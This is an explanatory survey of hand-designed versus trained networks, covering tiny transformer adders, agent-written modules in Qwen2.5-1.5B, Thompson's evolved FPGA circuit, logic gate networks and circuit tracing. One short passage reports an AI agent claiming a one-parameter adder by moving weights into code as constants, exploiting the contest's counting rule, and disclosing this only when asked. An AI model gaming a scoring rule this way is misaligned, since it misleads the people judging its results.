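| −1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

The three terms also cancel for larger differences. The last unit sums the 16 results and adds a bias of −15, so it outputs 1 if all 16 bytes match and 0 otherwise.

This test behaves like a logic operation only when its inputs are whole numbers. Between whole numbers, its output rises and falls in straight lines around a sharp peak, so a byte that is off by 0.1 scores 0.9, and nothing restores that score to 1. The design still works because every input and weight is a whole number, and a digital chip adds moderately large whole numbers without error.

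MD5 also has to add 32-bit numbers, and Jane Street's designers needed about 20 layers for a parallel carry adder. A two-layer threshold adder would be shallower, but it would need weights up to 2,147,483,648, and the usual 32-bit number format can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216 exactly. A parallel adder can keep its weights small. The standard design first computes two bits for each column, which record whether the column generates a carry (both digits are 1) and whether it would pass one on (exactly one digit is 1). It then merges neighbouring blocks of columns. A merged block generates a carry if its upper half does, or if its lower half does and its upper half passes it on. Blocks double in size each round, so five rounds cover 32 columns. Each round takes a few ReLU layers, so the total is roughly 20.

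Alex, a university student, opened the file and saw immediately that nobody had trained this network, because all the weights were whole numbers. Gradient descent moves weights by small fractions, and nothing in its formula would make them all land exactly on whole numbers. The 48 weights of the last layer also fell into three groups, and the biases before them held the same 16 bytes three times, shifted by one each time. He worked out the equality test from these patterns.

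The rest took him days. The network has about 2,500 layers of weights, and in about 1,500 of them, 80% of the units only copy a value forward. (A chip would use a wire, but a plain feedforward network has to carry a value through every layer until it is needed.) Merging copies and duplicates reduced about two million units to 75,000, which was still too many for the software he used to search for a solution. He made progress by guessing the network's purpose. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, and many hash functions also work in repeated blocks, so he compared the network's internal values with the outputs of several common hash functions and found that MD5 matched. The input that produces a 1 was two English words separated by a space, which he found with a large enough word list.

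The network was easy to recognise as designed but hard to understand, even though every part of it was exact. Knowing its purpose helped Alex more than access to the weights did.

He also found a bug that the designers had not intended. The network stores the length of the text, in bits, as four bytes. A length of 384 should be 128, 1, 0, 0, because the second byte counts 256s. The network instead put 384 into the first byte. When later layers converted that byte to binary, seven of the bits came out as 1 and the lowest "bit" as 130, which does add up to 384:

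130 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 384.

A wire in a gate circuit cannot carry a bit with the value 130. Although people designed this network as digital logic, it could fail this way only because it was built as a neural network.

### The smallest transformer that can add

AdderBoard, a contest that Dimitris Papailiopoulos set up in 2026, compares hand-written transformers with trained ones on a single task. Entrants submit a transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits, and the one with the fewest parameters wins. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must also have an attention layer and write its answer one digit at a time, and the code around it may not include anything specific to addition. Trained and hand-written entries have separate leaderboards.

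The contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. By spring 2026, entrants had reduced the record to 62 parameters for trained networks and 10 for hand-written ones. Arseniy Zarechnev, who then held second place among the trained entries with 67, got down to 57 with help from the AI model Claude (Zarechnev, 2026, *MicroAdder*). In October, *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) reported a 5-parameter adder that an AI agent had designed in eight minutes for $1.05.

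| Parameters | Origin of the weights | Made by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | Trained | Claude Code | 100% |
| 1,644 | Trained | Codex | 99.04% |
| 62 | Trained | An entrant using AI agents | 100% |
| 57 | Trained | Zarechnev and Claude | 100% |
| 10 | Designed | An entrant | 100% |
| 5 | Designed | Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's agent | 100% |

### How the five-parameter adder works

The agent's network represents digits as angles, with 36° per digit, so ten steps make a full circle. It reads and writes numbers with the lowest digit first. A fixed position signal repeats every 11 places, which lines up each digit of the first number with the matching digit of the second.

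One attention head averages the two digits in the current column. Doubling the average gives their sum. The other head looks at the previous column and compares the sum s of its two digits with the digit o that the network wrote there. If that column produced a carry, s − o is 9 or 10. Otherwise it is 0 or −1. A steep sigmoid separates the two cases and outputs a carry c of almost exactly 1 or 0. Each candidate digit k then gets the score

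cos(36° × (a + b + c − k)),

where a and b are the digits in the current column.

To add 79 and 84, the network starts with 9 + 4 = 13. That is 468°, the same angle as 3, so it writes 3. In the next column, s − o is 13 − 3 = 10, so there is a carry. The sum 7 + 8 + 1 = 16 has the same angle as 6, so the network writes 6. In the last column, s − o is 15 − 6 = 9, so there is another carry, and the network writes 1, giving 163.

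The score is the same cosine that the clock algorithm uses for modular addition, with a single frequency and a period of 10. But the agent chose it from the rules of the contest, without training anything. Methods other than gradient descent can therefore also lead to representing numbers on a circle.

The network is also partly digital. Its only memory of earlier columns is the digits it has already written, so choosing a digit removes small errors, as choosing a token does in a language model. The correct digit scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.81, a margin of 0.19.

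### A sum held in one activation

Other designs don't use carries. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-written network with 36 parameters that holds the entire sum in one activation. In one of its attention heads, the weight falls by a factor of ten from each position to the next, which supplies the powers of ten. The next layer multiplies the digits by these powers and adds up the results. The network writes the highest digit first and subtracts each digit it has written, so the activation always represents the part of the sum still to be written.

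To choose a digit in the tens column, it gives each candidate k the score −|R − 10(k + ½)|, where R is the remainder. For 47 + 36, R is 83. The digit 8 scores −|83 − 85| = −2 and the digit 7 scores −|83 − 75| = −8, so it writes 8, which leaves 3 for the last column. (The last column needs a different offset, because otherwise 2 and 3 would tie.)

This is a digital-to-analogue converter in base ten, followed by a conversion back to digits. Its weakness is that it needs high precision to distinguish the largest possible sum, 19,999,999,998, from the number below it. 32-bit floating-point numbers are accurate to only about 7 decimal digits, so the network uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16. A 33-parameter entry on the leaderboard also uses 64-bit numbers. Von Neumann considered a precision of one part in a million impossible for an analogue machine. This network needs one part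 in 20 billion, which its analogue design achieves only because a digital chip simulates it.

The designer doubts that training could find this solution. The scores are so large that they would make training unstable, and almost nobody trains in 64-bit precision.

### What the trained adder learned

Zarechnev's network has one layer with one attention head, followed by two units that use a smooth variant of ReLU. Each position has a vector of five numbers, two for the digit and three for its place. Zarechnev required the ten digits to lie at equal intervals on a circle, and training determined the radius, the starting angle and the spacing. The learned spacing was 7.7°, so the digits lie along a slightly curved arc of 69° rather than around the whole circle.

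Attention selects the two digits of a column by position and averages their vectors. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to the previous version, shows that one coordinate of these vectors rises steadily with the digit, so the average encodes the sum. The two units then detect whether the sum reaches ten. A version with one unit got only 60% of the digits right.

Much like the threshold adder, the network computes an analogue sum and then makes a fairly sharp decision. Zarechnev's account of how carries travel is less clear. Zarechnev writes that the network must predict them from the input digits because earlier outputs aren't available. But the network outputs the lowest digit first, so the previous output digit is already available, and Zarechnev later writes that the 57-parameter version does pass carries along through its outputs.

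Training also needed a lot of help, because random sums rarely contain long chains of carries. Zarechnev started with a mixture in which 80% of the examples were rich in carries and gradually reduced that share. With an earlier 74-parameter version, this raised the success rate from about one random start in ten to three out of three, though that is a small sample.

The network is also small partly by design. Starting from another entrant's 242-parameter network, Zarechnev repeatedly looked for patterns in the trained weights and built them into the next version. For instance, when one row of a matrix came out near zero, he removed it. In the final network, the same block of ten numbers is used to send information about digits through attention, to feed the two units' outputs back into the main vector, and to turn the result into scores for the ten digits. Search found the numbers within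 limits that a person and an AI model had set.

Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* gives a cleaner comparison between a design and its trained counterpart. Liu replaced attention with a layer that combines three neighbouring columns, and worked out by hand that weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would work. About ten parameters would then be enough for 99.5% accuracy, with failures only when three carries occur in a row. He then trained a larger network of the same type, and its first layer learned weights in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, matching the ratio he had worked out by hand.

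### What the parameter counts leave out

AdderBoard counts a reused number only once and doesn't count fixed position signals. The five-parameter adder uses such a signal to align digits, and its cosine is part of the architecture rather than a learned function. By this measure, a ripple-carry adder would have no parameters, because its design consists entirely of the choice of gates and their wiring.

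The 36-parameter network's count depends heavily on the rules. The network has 95 nonzero weights, but the count drops to 36 if direct copies are left out and repeated values are counted once. *TinyAdder*, the page with the designer's code, also has a 9-parameter version and says that it is pushing the rules. A rival contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, is stricter and counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers. Zarechnev's count of 57 leaves out ten frozen values, eight of which are zeros.

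In the session after the five-parameter design, an agent in Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's system found the loophole in two and a half minutes. It "reached one parameter" by moving the other four weights into the program as constants, and pointed this out when asked about possible problems with the result. A stricter count put the total back at five.

This makes it hard to say how much more capacity a trained network needs than a designed one. Zarechnev compares a trained network of 57 parameters with hand-written networks of 36 to 40 and puts the ratio at 1.43. The ratio is 5.7 against the ten-parameter entry and 11.4 against the agent's design. The smallest designs also rely most on structure that the rules don't count, so the higher ratios partly reflect how the networks are scored.

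### AI agents that write weights

All of these adders are separate small networks. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent build an adder inside an existing small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The agent could read the model's weights and add attention heads and neurons to its layers, but it was not allowed to use gradient descent or fit weights to the answers of example problems. It could run the model 50 times, on up to 512 prompts each time, and only on sums of up to 12 digits.

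All ten sessions produced adders that got every sum right in a hidden test with numbers of up to 30 digits. Five of the sessions used an even smaller model. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero trained a small set of extra weights for Qwen2.5-1.5B in the normal way on 25,600 examples. That version scored 91.5% on sums of up to 12 digits, 13% on 13 to 20 digits and 0% beyond that.

One of the agent's adders has 330 neurons and 90 attention heads in six layers. It finds the matching digits, works out which columns generate a carry and which pass one on, and uses this to find the carry into the current column. An engineer would recognise it as a carry-lookahead adder in base ten. But it looks at only a limited number of columns. According to the session reports, it can make an error when each column's digits add up to 9 in a run of five to eight columns, because such columns pass a carry along.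 A sum such as 555,555 + 444,445 has a run of five. With random digits, five given columns all add up to 9 only one time in 100,000, so the test would probably miss the problem, although the description of the circuit shows it.

The ten adders do the same job with anywhere from 248 to 6,358 new neurons, so a wide variety of solutions is not a sign of training either.

The agent also wrote multiplication for numbers of up to 20 digits, although it could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits. The resulting models scored 100% at the lengths where the original had failed, compared with at most 2.1% for the trained alternative. Modules for six reasoning tasks raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35 scored by a model from the same family almost five times its size.

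Each added part has a multiplier that is zero unless the prompt has a particular form. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the model made identical predictions with and without the combined modules. Engineers aim for this kind of clean interface, and here it is built from the same components as a trained network. The restriction also makes the modules narrow, and the addition module responds to only one wording of the question. Four of the 45 finished modules for multiplication and reasoning still had small side effects. Design and search also overlapped somewhat, because in 21 of 55 sessions the agent used small numerical searches to set some of the constants.

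### A circuit that evolution found

The opposite combination, a circuit of logic gates that nobody designed, dates from 1996. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can reconfigure. Each cell can compute any logic function of two inputs and pass signals to its four neighbours. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner of the chip, each configured by 18 bits.

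The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no components outside the chip and no clock to time the input, which would have made the task easy. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so it could pass through at least 20,000 cells in a row during one cycle of the 10 kHz wave.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm:

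1. Start with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip and play ten half-second bursts of tone, five of each frequency.
3. Score the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
4. Keep the best string unchanged. Produce the other 49 by recombining good strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.
5. Repeat.

The graded score was essential. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1. Gradient descent has a similar difficulty with step functions, because small improvements don't change the result.

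The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on Thompson's oscilloscope. He ran the process for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

To find the cells that mattered, he then traced every wire that could lead to the output, which left out about half the circuit. Next he ablated cells one at a time by fixing them at a constant 0 or 1, and kept each one fixed if performance did not suffer. The circuit needed 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. Fixing one such cell still badly hurt performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

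### Why the gates were not doing logic

A logic gate is a small group of transistors with high gain. It produces clean 0s and 1s if its inputs are near the standard voltages and it has time to settle. Designers guarantee both conditions, usually with a clock and rules about feedback. Thompson's algorithm had no such rules. It connected gates in loops and kept whatever improved the score.

Some intermediate circuits produced output that oscillated faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, at a voltage slightly below the normal level for a 1. Thompson therefore described the system as continuous in both time and value, despite its digital parts. The evidence for the final circuit is less direct, because its output was clean and he inferred its internal behavior from the earlier waveforms. The cells without a connecting wire support his interpretation, since no logic diagram could explain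 their effect.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings, as an analogue circuit does. It worked across the 10-degree range of temperatures during the experiment, but when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he moved the best configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

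Gates alone, then, do not make a computation digital. Digital behaviour also requires restrictions on how the gates interact, and the search had none.

An ordinary neural network can't have hidden couplings of this kind. During training, the chip evaluates a formula, and one unit can affect another only through the terms in that formula, so researchers can list every possible path of influence. The closest equivalent is a small side effect within the formula, such as interference between features, which gradient descent can use if doing so reduces the error.

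### Training gates with gradient descent

In 2022, Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced the differentiable logic gate network, a more controlled way to search for gate circuits. Each node has two inputs and must end up computing one of the 16 possible logic functions of two bits. Choosing one has no gradient, so training uses a blend of them all.

First, each function gets a version that accepts values between 0 and 1. As *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains, AND becomes the product ab. OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. With inputs of exactly 0 or 1, these give the usual truth tables. The node then outputs a weighted average of all 16. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) writes this as

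o = Σ pᵢ fᵢ(a, b), with pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ),

where gradient descent adjusts the 16 numbers wᵢ. After training, the node keeps only the function with the largest weight.

Suppose a node is 70% OR, 20% XOR and 10% AND, and its inputs are 0.9 and 0.2. The three functions give 0.92, 0.74 and 0.18, so the node outputs 0.81. In the finished circuit, the node is an OR gate. If the training weights were closer to 51% OR and 49% AND, replacing the mixture with OR would change the node's behaviour much more, and a network that did well in training could do worse as a circuit.

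The finished circuits are fast because they contain no multiplications. Petersen's group reported processing more than a million handwritten digits per second on one processor core. In 2024 a version for images, with 61 million gates, reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best conventional networks exceed 99%. For data in tables, *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes logic networks as competitive in accuracy with small conventional networks while using orders of magnitude less computation. It also notes that logic networks are difficult to train and soon stop improving.

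These networks are particularly hard to train when they are deep. If all 16 functions have equal weight, each function and its negation average to ½, so the node outputs ½ whatever its inputs are. Early in training, little information gets through many such layers. Ordinary deep networks avoid a similar problem by adding a layer's input to its output, but the sum of two bits may not be a bit. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) instead gives every gate direct access to both the original input and the previous layer.

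Other work loosens the restrictions on the gates:

- *LILogic Net* (2025) learns which outputs each gate should receive, where earlier versions had fixed wiring.
- *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) builds small trees of gates and applies each tree across a whole image.
- *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) learns the entries of a gate's truth table directly. A gate with four inputs then needs 16 parameters instead of 65,536.

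### Are the learned circuits readable?

Every gate in such a circuit has a known function, so in one sense nothing is hidden. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) uses this property to turn a trained network into logical rules. The network's first layer turns measurements into bits by comparing them with learned thresholds, and the next layers combine the bits. Algebra software then simplifies the resulting logic into rules, which people can read if there are few enough of them.

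Even here, the final decision comes from a weighted sum. The last layer adds up the rules that support each class and outputs the class with the highest total, so no single rule has to be right.

In an image classifier with tens of millions of gates, it is easy to say what each gate does, but that doesn't explain why the circuit recognises a cat. Alex had the same difficulty with a designed network, even though its parts belonged to a known algorithm with repeated blocks. Readability seems to depend more on size and organisation than on whether the parts are gates or weighted-sum units.

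### How much comes from the search

Much of what looks strange about learned arithmetic also appears in designed networks. Hand-written adders hold a whole sum in one activation, place digits on a circle and depend on extremely precise numbers. Liu's design and his trained network have nearly the same weights. These features come mainly from the weighted-sum unit, which can add many magnitudes in one step, and from tasks that suit it. The circle also arises because digits wrap round at ten.

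Search contributes more to the lack of order. Thompson's gates formed no separate modules and relied on the physical quirks of one particular chip. In trained networks, the frequencies used for modular addition depend on the random starting weights, and hundreds of inaccurate units cancel one another's errors. None of the designed networks in this section works that way. But designers also give up order when the rules reward it. AdderBoard's smallest entries reuse the same few numbers for unrelated purposes, which an engineer would normally avoid because changing a number for one purpose would break the others.

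Search also rules out some solutions that a network can represent. Two layers of threshold gates can compute parity, and so can suitably designed transformers. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, because every flip changes the answer, so the paper concludes that transformers cannot learn it at those lengths. In experiments, trained transformers had the same bias toward functions with many such inputs.

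The restrictions on a search affect the resulting circuit as much as the use of search itself. Thompson's search and Petersen's both started from gates and a graded score. Petersen's method produces a digital circuit because it forces every node to become a proper gate at the end, whereas Thompson's search had no such restriction and produced an analogue circuit.

These comparisons involve different tasks, sizes and rules, so they can't show precisely how much each of the two causes contributes. Eight-bit addition would be a good test because three of the four combinations already exist for it: the ripple-carry adder, the two-layer threshold adder and Primozic's trained network. The fourth would be a logic gate network trained on the same sums. If it learned to pass carries from column to column, that would suggest Primozic's waves came mostly from the weighted-sum units and their activation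 function. If it learned a correct but tangled circuit with no recognisable carries, that would point to the search as the main cause.

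## Whether trained networks divide into reusable parts

Thompson's evolved circuit had no separate modules, while the modules that an AI agent wrote into Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly had clean boundaries. An ordinary trained network could resemble either. This matters for understanding or repairing a network, because people can study a modular system one part at a time.

### Measuring modularity

The components of an engineered module connect densely to one another and sparsely to anything outside. Modules also have defined interfaces, and engineers reuse them. For example, many of a processor's instructions use the same adder.

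Researchers can look for each property in a network:

| Property | Measurement | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dense inside, few connections between | Share of connection strength that leaves each group of units | The groups may exist only in other coordinates |
| Defined interface | Replace the signal that one part sends to another, and check the output | The replacement may be unlike anything the network normally produces |
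| Reuse | Find a part in one task, alter it, and check other tasks | A redundant pathway may take over |

A common score for connections is the normalised cut. For two groups A and B, it is

cut/vol(A) + cut/vol(B),

where cut is the total strength of the connections between the groups. The volume of a group, vol, adds up the connection strengths at each of its units, so connections inside the group count twice. Take six units in two groups of three, with every connection of strength 1. If each group is fully connected inside and a single connection joins the groups, each volume is 7 and the score is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. If every unit connects to every other, nine connections cross the boundary, each volume is 15, and the score rises to 1.2.

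Daniel Filan and colleagues applied this score to trained networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) and found that they were typically more clustered than untrained networks, and often more clustered than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. The shuffled comparison matters more because a few very large weights can produce clusters by chance.

A cluster of connections may have no identifiable function. In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues started from functions instead and searched for the weights that a network needs for each one. They found that common types of network fail to reuse parts, even when the same operation applies to different inputs. A network whose connections form clusters may therefore still not reuse its parts.

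### Circuits in an image classifier

The early evidence for parts came from vision models. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, traced circuits in an image classifier neuron by neuron. One circuit, which recognises dogs' heads, has a pathway for heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

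These pathways are recognisable parts with a sensible division of labour. They are also two copies of nearly the same computation, where a programmer would probably write one routine and flip the image. (A standard image network has no operation for flipping, so the duplication may be the best it can do.)

Neurons in language models are harder to read in this way, partly because features share them.

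### Tracing steps in a language model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that Anthropic developed to get around this. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of a language model's blocks of weighted-sum units. It has far more units than the original, but only a few are active at a time, and many of these stand for something a person can name. Researchers then analyse one prompt at a time:

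1. They run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. They add correction terms for whatever the second network gets wrong, and hold the attention pattern fixed.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activation times the weight between them.
4. They delete the features and links with little influence on the answer, and group the remaining features by meaning.

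The method produces a graph of the steps from prompt to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

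Such graphs are hypotheses, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this one on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then gave capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

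The replacement directly tests an interface. The computation that finds the capital returned the right result when given a different state, much as a subroutine can take a different argument. The interface has limits, though, because some replacements, all of them places other than US states, needed a stronger intervention.

The same study found that a model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, as Willison (2025) summarises it in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite were active in all three, while other features tracked the language of the answer. Replacing the "opposite" features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in whichever language the question used. The overlap was greatest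 in the middle layers. Features near the input and output, where the model has to deal with particular words, were more specific to each language.

### How much the tracings cover

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

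Ameisen and colleagues give more specific figures for a smaller model with 18 layers. When the second network completely replaced the original blocks, without corrections, it predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. Deleting weak links typically cuts the number of features in a graph by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. The smaller graph still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links.

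The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one position to another. This is like knowing what travels along each wire in an engineered system but not what sets the switches.

The method can also show fewer steps than the network takes. *Cross-layer transcoders*, the type of second network that Anthropic used, allow a feature to affect all later layers directly. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tested them on a toy network whose circuit was known. The transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. The penalty that keeps few features active can encourage this. Because the bias is toward single steps, the two steps found in the Dallas example are more believable. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because the method could produce such a path even if the network had none.

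Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, one public software library supports models including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that standard training tends to produce poorly organised networks, even when the outputs are excellent. They call a representation fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if functions that should be independent affect each other. They compare this to spaghetti code, in which copies of the same routine are scattered across files and a change to one thing breaks another. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each function and keeps the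 functions separate.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered 9 in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. A single adding mechanism should give the same total whatever the objects are. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they point out that its correct answers could come from one shared mechanism or from many separate ones that all work. Outputs alone can't show which, so they studied networks small enough to see completely.

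The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next 15 by changing and combining the networks that generated the chosen images. The algorithm started with tiny networks and occasionally added units and connections. Users had no set target and chose whatever looked interesting.

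Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Every hidden unit also has one value per pixel, so researchers can display its behaviour on all possible inputs as a picture. The units use various activation functions, including sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so a single unit can create left-right symmetry and pass it on to later units.

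Kumar and colleagues took the network for a picture of a skull and rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that computes the same thing. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it with gradient descent to produce the same picture. The two skulls look identical, but the hidden units do not:

| | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Appears in early layers and persists | Absent from all 12 layers before the output |
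| Hidden units | 24 distinct patterns, some matching the outline, eyes, nose or mouth | Many more patterns, often with fine detail unrelated to a skull |
| Changing one weight | Often changes one feature and leaves a recognisable skull | Distorts the picture and breaks the symmetry |

For the last row, the researchers varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. They found no weight in the trained network with a comparable effect. They chose which examples to show but also published the complete set.

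The cause may be the sequence of earlier images that led to the picture, rather than gradient descent itself. The skull image's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a face, so later features built on that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that used the same kind of evolution to reproduce finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals.

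### How far the skull generalises

The comparison shows that two networks can have the same outputs but very different organisation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general claim that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still respond differently to interventions. The skull is weak evidence about how common the bad kind of organisation is in large models.

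A network that learns a single picture gains nothing from using one mechanism for both halves if it has enough units to draw each half separately. A language model has to handle addition in an enormous number of sentences, and learning a separate mechanism for each would use up its weights. Kumar and colleagues propose training a network on many skull images to see whether its mechanisms become unified, but they expect fracture to persist wherever examples are scarce.

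The evolved networks are also an unusual standard for comparison. Users selected their ancestors over many generations, and a network was more likely to have descendants if small changes to it produced sensible new pictures. The weight test therefore measures something close to what the users were selecting for. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) re-creates Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users. This could provide an independent comparison, although reproducing the quality of the representations was not one of the study's goals.

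For these small networks, Kumar and colleagues have a good answer to another objection, that the trained network might be well organised in some other set of coordinates, with each concept spread over many units. They found the same disorder in the main directions of variation in the activations. They also changed many weights at once along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of units. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's did not.

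### Getting better parts from gradient descent

Later work shows that gradient descent can produce more symmetrical hidden units on the same pictures. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the wiring of an evolved network, drew new values for its connection weights and trained it again. Some hidden units became symmetrical, but the result was fragile. They also started from fully connected networks and repeatedly removed one of any two units with very similar patterns, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical units.

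A network's score is the fraction of its nonzero weights that can each be changed slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the subject of the picture, such as a skull. Networks reduced by removing similar units scored 0.05 to 0.07 at the low end, and higher with better optimisers. Networks reduced to the same size by three standard ways of removing weights scored 0. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular network depth. A weight that has no effect on the picture also passes, so the score partly measures robustness.

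Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a study with two of Kumar's co-authors, changed the training objective. A second network tries to compress the activations of the first and rebuild them. The first network then minimises

task error + λ × rebuilding error,

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. Activations with a simple regular pattern are easier to rebuild, so the first network benefits from making its activations regular. The second network learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones and the pressure would disappear.

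On a butterfly picture, the method produced more symmetrical units, though not from every random start. It also shortened the delay before grokking, a late jump in accuracy on unseen examples. For division modulo 97, a transformer with weight decay typically needed 98,000 training steps, and the best version of the method reduced this to 8,000. These counts exclude the training of the second network. Another version reduced the number to 13,000 when the second network learned and to 33,000 when its weights were random and fixed. Much of that gain therefore came from compressing the activations rather than from a learned model of good organisation.

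A network can also be regular without being modular. One of the improved butterfly networks had many redundant units, each with a regular pattern, where an engineer would want only one.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

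To find circuits, the OpenAI team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and individual channels) that could still perform it when every other node was fixed at its average activation.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind.
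2. A second neuron in that layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. A positive value favours a closing double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so 32 of them are not used for this task. The connections are few enough to inspect by hand, but the circuit is not isolated from the rest of the network.

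Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. This is an analogue measurement followed by a digital decision. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long nested lists would therefore cause errors. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

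Averaged over the tasks, circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with equal loss. Removing a circuit's few nodes badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. On more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Chips multiply full matrices efficiently, but they lose that efficiency when the nonzero weights are scattered. Making sparse models larger improved both their ability and their readability, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

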